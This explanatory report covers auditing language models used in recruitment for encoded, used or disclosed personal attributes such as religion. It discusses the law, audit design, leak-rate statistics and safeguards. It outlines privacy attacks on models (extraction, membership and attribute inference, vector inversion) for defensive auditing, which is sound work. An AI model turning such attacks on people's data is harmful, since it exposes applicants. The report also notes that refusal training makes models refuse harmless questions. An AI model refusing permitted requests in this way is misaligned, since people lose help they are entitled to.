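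In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority. The order can't repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue under it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected applicant is suing Workday, which sells screening software, for discrimination on grounds including race, age and disability. A federal court in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, and in 2025 it let the age claims go forward as a nationwide collective action.

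The EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and requires its providers to examine their data for bias. A law approved in June 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, and those for recruitment now start in December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Until then, a rejected applicant in Europe may struggle to find evidence of bias because they see only one decision. Data protection law can help by letting the applicant ask for meaningful information about the logic involved when an employer makes a significant decision entirely by automated means. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice held that this means explaining the procedure and principles the company actually applied to the person's data. An employer that only passed on the model's own reasoning would probably not meet this requirement, since in the résumé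 experiments that reasoning left out the race and gender that had changed the result.

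## Designing a privacy audit and choosing safeguards

A company that claims its model contains no personal data must be able to prove it. According to the EDPB, if a data protection authority can't confirm the claim from the company's documents, it can treat that as a breach of the GDPR's accountability rule. An employer accused of discrimination may also have to show how its model reached a decision. Both the company and the employer need an audit that tests separately whether the model encodes an attribute, uses it, or discloses it.

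### Planning the audit

Suppose a recruitment agency in Lisbon runs an open model on its own servers to screen applications. It also sends one averaged vector per applicant to a search contractor. To find out what the model does with applicants' religion, the agency could follow five steps:

1. Define the attribute. People convert or lose their faith, so the agency has to decide in advance which answers count as correct.
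2. Choose the people. Public figures show what the model is able to store, and invented people show what it guesses from a name. Little-known people are the most like the applicants.
3. Decide whose access to imitate. A rejected applicant sees one decision, a recruiter can type any prompt, and the contractor holds the vectors.
4. Run a separate test for each finding.
5. Compare each result with a baseline, and report how uncertain it is.

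| Question | Test | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model encode religion? | Train a probe on some people's hidden states and test it on others | A probe on the name's token embeddings, and one trained on shuffled labels |
| Does it use religion? | Swap the names, or neutralise the religion direction, and compare decisions | Rerunning the same prompt, or an equally large edit in a random direction |
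| Can outsiders learn it? | Ask about people's religion in many wordings, and run a probe on the exported vectors | A guess from name and country, and the answers for invented people |

An audit's result can depend on which kind of access it tests. If the agency only typed prompts, it would learn nothing about what the contractor could read from the vectors. The EDPB accepts that a model open only to employees may need different testing from a public one, but it also expects companies to consider people who gain access without permission.

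Testing more attributes also produces more false alarms. If the agency tests 50 at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect two or three false alarms even if the model encodes none of the attributes.

### What 300 clean answers show

Suppose the agency picks 300 past applicants at random and asks the model once for each person's home address. It never gets a correct one. The true leak rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of 300 clean answers in a row is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

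(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The agency can therefore report a leak rate of at most about 1%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of queries, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers with no leak.

The 1% bound covers only prompts like the ones the agency tried, because the formula treats the 300 queries as a random sample from a larger set with the same wording, language, model version and kind of applicant. An attacker would instead try many wordings and keep the one that works best. The bound could be correct for the agency's plain questions even if quoting a line from someone's old web page made the model complete their address every time.

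The 300 queries also have to be independent. If the agency asked about 30 people in ten wordings each, and the model leaks a given address in every wording or in none, the agency has only 30 independent cases and the bound rises to 9.5%. The bound also rises, from 1% to about 1.2%, if the agency's scoring software misses one leak in five.

Even a good sample can't show that a model meets the EDPB's test for anonymity, which requires the likelihood of extraction to be insignificant for any person in the training data. If a model was trained on text about 10 million people and an audit shows that it leaks the addresses of at most 1% of them, that could still be 100,000 people. An auditor therefore also has to look for the people most at risk, such as those whose details appear many times or are very unusual.

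### When a guess is often right

Correct answers about religion are harder to interpret than correct addresses, because a model can get many of them right by guessing the most common religion. In this invented example, 300 volunteers tell the agency their religion, and 234 of them are Catholic. The model is right about 240 people (80%), but it would be right about 234 (78%) if it always answered "Catholic".

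The two methods give different answers for 30 people. The model is correct for 18 of them, and the constant guess is correct for the other 12. The difference in average accuracy is 2 percentage points (6/300), with a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 points (1.96 × √30 / 300). This is therefore no good evidence that the model does better than the constant guess.

But the average doesn't show how informative the model's unusual answers are. For those 30 people, the model named a religion other than Catholicism, or none, and it was right 60% of the time (95% interval: 42% to 75%), although only 22% of the volunteers aren't Catholic. An employer who saw such an answer could learn something true about the applicant.

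The unusual answers may still be guesses from surnames, so the agency should also ask about invented people with similar names.

### Finding out the true answers

The audit requires a list of applicants' real religions, which the agency has no other reason to collect and which would be easier to misuse than anything in the hidden states. The test can also be a legal risk. France's data protection authority, CNIL, is developing a library of privacy tests called PANAME with three partners. CNIL's call for organisations to try the library, *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), warns that extracting data from a model can itself count as processing personal data. Testers must not base decisions about individuals on the results, and they need a legal basis and safeguards such as a secure environment, restricted access and a record of what they do.

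Using volunteers deals with consent but biases the sample. In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) report that ordinary people testing GPT-4o with LMP2 tended to avoid sensitive features when harmless ones were also offered. Recruiting people specifically to test a medical condition might help, but those who agree may be the ones who have already discussed it online, which would make leaks look more common than they are.

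In a self-audit, people can judge the model's answers themselves, so the auditor needs only their verdict. However, their personal details may still reach the model's provider. LMP2 didn't keep the values people typed after the session ended, but the provider received their names and the first two letters of each value. Running an open model on the person's own computer would avoid this.

Self-audits are also easy to misread. Some readers of the LMP2 work took a correct answer as proof of memorisation, and others confused the model's associations with a chatbot's memory settings. Staufer and colleagues recommend that every audit define what it counts as an association and what the answers can establish. They also found practical limits:

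- Adding "from Stuttgart" to a common name may pick out the right Jane Doe, but it may also steer the model towards a stereotype.
- The prompts were in English and the Latin alphabet, so the results may not apply to other languages and scripts.
- Many chatbots search the web, so an answer may come from a page that changes the next day.

The researchers therefore want tools to show how answers vary with the wording of a prompt and to export the prompts, model version, time and number of queries. This record would help someone challenge a false claim, but they would also need somebody to send it to. The researchers warn that without a way to get errors corrected, an audit may only identify problems.

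A developer can avoid using real people's labels by adding invented people to the training data. Suppose the developer writes biographies of 1,000 invented people, assigns each person one of ten religions at random, and flips a coin for each biography to decide whether to include it in training. The names carry no information about religion, so guessing is right 10% of the time. If the trained model is right about 35% of the included people and 10% of the others, it has stored the association between name and religion for some of the included people.

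Planting facts in the training data is the cleanest test available, but only someone who controls the training can run it. It also measures only how well the model recalls facts that are worded and repeated like the planted ones. A real person may appear in twenty differently worded articles, and a model may learn more from those than from one short biography.

### What regulators recommend

CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) is the most practical official guide. Under its guidance, a company that trains a model on personal data should always assess whether the model is anonymous, and in most cases it should attack the model to find out. Warning signs include training data that contains names, exact birth dates, duplicates, or unusual people, and a model that is large relative to its data. The absence of these signs doesn't prove that the model is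 safe.

CNIL recommends trying easy attacks before harder ones. In its example, a hospital takes a model trained on public text and trains it further on medical reports in which codes replace patients' names. Simple prompts then extract personal data that the model learned from the public text. The hospital can stop there and assume that patients' data is just as easy to extract, or it can run more difficult attacks to measure the risk to patients separately. Stopping saves work, but the hospital then has to protect the model as though anyone could extract a diagnosis from it.

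The EDPB lists similar attacks, including attribute inference and membership inference, and warns that withstanding them is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. It wants companies to document who tested the model, when, how and with what results. According to *CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR*, CNIL also accepts that tests and simulated attacks may show whether a model has learned about a particular person, which could matter to someone making an access request.

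Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) puts more weight on how people access a model. ICO's *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI* notes that a provider can monitor an API for suspicious queries but has much less control once customers have the whole model. The audit toolkit, ICO's *Information security and integrity*, recommends different measures for each case and also recommends limiting how many queries one person can make. In May 2026 the ICO (2026) was still developing a code of practice on AI.

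Software may make these tests easier to run. CNIL and its partners planned to release PANAME in autumn 2026, and *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit from Meta that runs membership inference, extraction and reconstruction attacks. But these attacks mainly detect traces of training data. They could miss a guess that a model makes from the name of an applicant who was never in that data, and they don't test whether a model uses religion when it selects applicants to interview.

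### What developers report

Leading developers publish system cards, which describe a model's training and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5* card treats personal data as a category of disallowed content. Another model grades whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policy, and gpt-5-thinking scored slightly lower than the earlier o3. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* card describes filters that reduce personal information in the training data. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes tests of whether the model helps users with tracking and surveillance.

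These are useful tests of misuse, but they don't measure what associations a model stores. A model can get a perfect score by refusing every request for an address, even if a probe could find a great deal about the person in its hidden states. It could also pass while treating applicants differently because of their names. A more informative card would report accuracy separately for public, little-known and invented people, next to the accuracy of guessing from the name alone.

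### Matching safeguards to findings

The right safeguard depends on what the audit found and on where the attribute came from:

| Safeguard | Finding it addresses | Effect on stored facts | Effect on name-based guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering and deduplicating training data | Encoded | Fewer of them | Little or none |
| Differential privacy | Encoded | Limits facts from one or a few records | Little or none |
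| Removing names before a decision | Used | Blocks them unless other details identify the person | Blocks them, but other cues remain |
| Refusing questions about private people | Disclosed in answers | Hides them from users | Hides them if the refusal covers guesses |
| Guarding stored vectors | Disclosed through vectors | Hides them from outsiders | Hides them from outsiders |

Filtering and deduplication change the training data before the model learns from it. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generate a passage that appears ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appears once. But deduplication removes only copies and near-copies, so twenty separate articles about João Ferreira's faith would all remain. Filters miss some names, and a strict filter would also remove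 facts that users legitimately want, such as a senator's party.

Removing names before a decision takes little effort and worked well in the Japanese résumé test, apart from one model's refusals. But it can't help when the task depends on who the person is.

Before training a model to refuse, the developer has to decide who counts as private. Refusals can also reveal information. If a model refuses to discuss João Ferreira's health but responds that it has no information about an invented João Pereira, a user may infer that it has some about Ferreira. An audit should therefore compare refusals for real and invented names. Refusal training will also make the model refuse harmless questions, including some from people asking about themselves.

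Rate limits slow attackers who query a model repeatedly. If a model produces someone's phone number in 0.01% of replies, an attacker needs about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of seeing it. A limit of 100 queries a day would spread those attempts over 69 days, unless the attacker opens more accounts. The ICO also suggests withholding confidence scores that an attacker could exploit, but honest users may need them to judge whether to trust an answer.

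Stored vectors need the same protection as the text behind them, because attackers can sometimes rebuild that text and because training a model to hide race in one vector left race readable in another. The ICO advises encrypting personal data, limiting access to staff who need it, and deleting intermediate files as soon as possible, which is a sensible starting point. These steps take some extra storage and administration and slow the work somewhat, but they don't affect the model's answers. The agency in Lisbon could start by asking whether its contractor needs the vectors.

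### What differential privacy guarantees

The limit that differential privacy puts on the effect of any single record has a precise definition. Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

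The parameter δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 0.5, and ignoring δ, any outcome is at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely with João's record as without it. Someone who studies the finished model can therefore learn little about whether the record was used in training, or about anything that appears only in it. Unlike testing, this guarantee covers any attack, including ones nobody has invented yet.

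Developers usually achieve this by capping each example's influence on the weights at every training step and then adding random noise. The noise hides the contribution of any one example, but it also makes learning less accurate.

The guarantee covers a single record, but one person may appear in many. If João appears in k records, the factor grows to e^(kε). With ε = 0.5, the factor is about 12 for five records and about 22,000 for twenty, which is no protection in practice. A hospital can avoid this by treating all of a patient's notes as one record. A developer training on web data can't easily do the same, because it would first have to work out which pages are about which João Ferreira.

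Google trained VaultGemma (2025), an open model with 1 billion parameters, using differential privacy with ε of at most 2 for sequences of 1,024 tokens. It found no detectable memorisation of the training text, but the model performed only about as well as models trained without differential privacy some five years earlier. Google also cautions that the model may have learned a fact that appears in many sequences. Differential privacy is therefore most attractive for further training on a small, sensitive dataset, where the developer knows which records belong to whom.

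Auditors can test a developer's claim of differential privacy. Suppose the developer claims ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, and a coin flip decided whether each planted record went into training. If the claim is true, an attacker can guess which records were included with at most e^0.5 / (1 + e^0.5), or about 62%, accuracy on average. Getting 80 out of 100 right would be strong evidence that the claim is false. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts a method by Steinke and colleagues to run this kind of test without planting records. It uses random strings that already occur in web text, such as cryptographic hashes, because an auditor can generate new strings of the same kind to compare with those in the training data. The strings contain no personal attributes such as religion or health, so the test measures memorisation in general, not what a model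 has learned about people.

### Does encoding alone need a remedy?

An audit will find some attributes that the model encodes but neither uses nor discloses, and there is a good case for leaving these alone. If a model summarises a senator's speech and the hidden states are then discarded, the senator isn't harmed by the fact that a probe could have read their party from those states. Erasing the party takes work and may damage related information, such as which state the senator represents. A model also learns so many correlated facts about people that a developer who tried to erase every sensitive one might never finish.

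The findings "not used" and "not disclosed" describe the system only on the day of the audit. The agency might later start logging hidden states or give the contractor a copy of the model. It might also train the model further to predict which applicants will stay in a job, and religion could begin to affect that score. Attacks also improve, which is why CNIL recommends that providers recheck their analysis regularly. The EDPB wants them to consider unintended reuse and disclosure.

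This reply is a better reason to repeat the audit than to erase everything in advance. The agency could record that the model encodes religion, keep the vectors in-house and test again before any change in the model, its task or who has access. That record could also matter if someone later extracts personal data from the model. If the provider had considered the model anonymous, it may have to notify CNIL within 72 hours, and CNIL can require it to retrain or delete the model. But CNIL says the provider isn't necessarily at fault if it had done a sufficient, well-documented analysis and an unforeseeable advance in attacks made the extraction possible.
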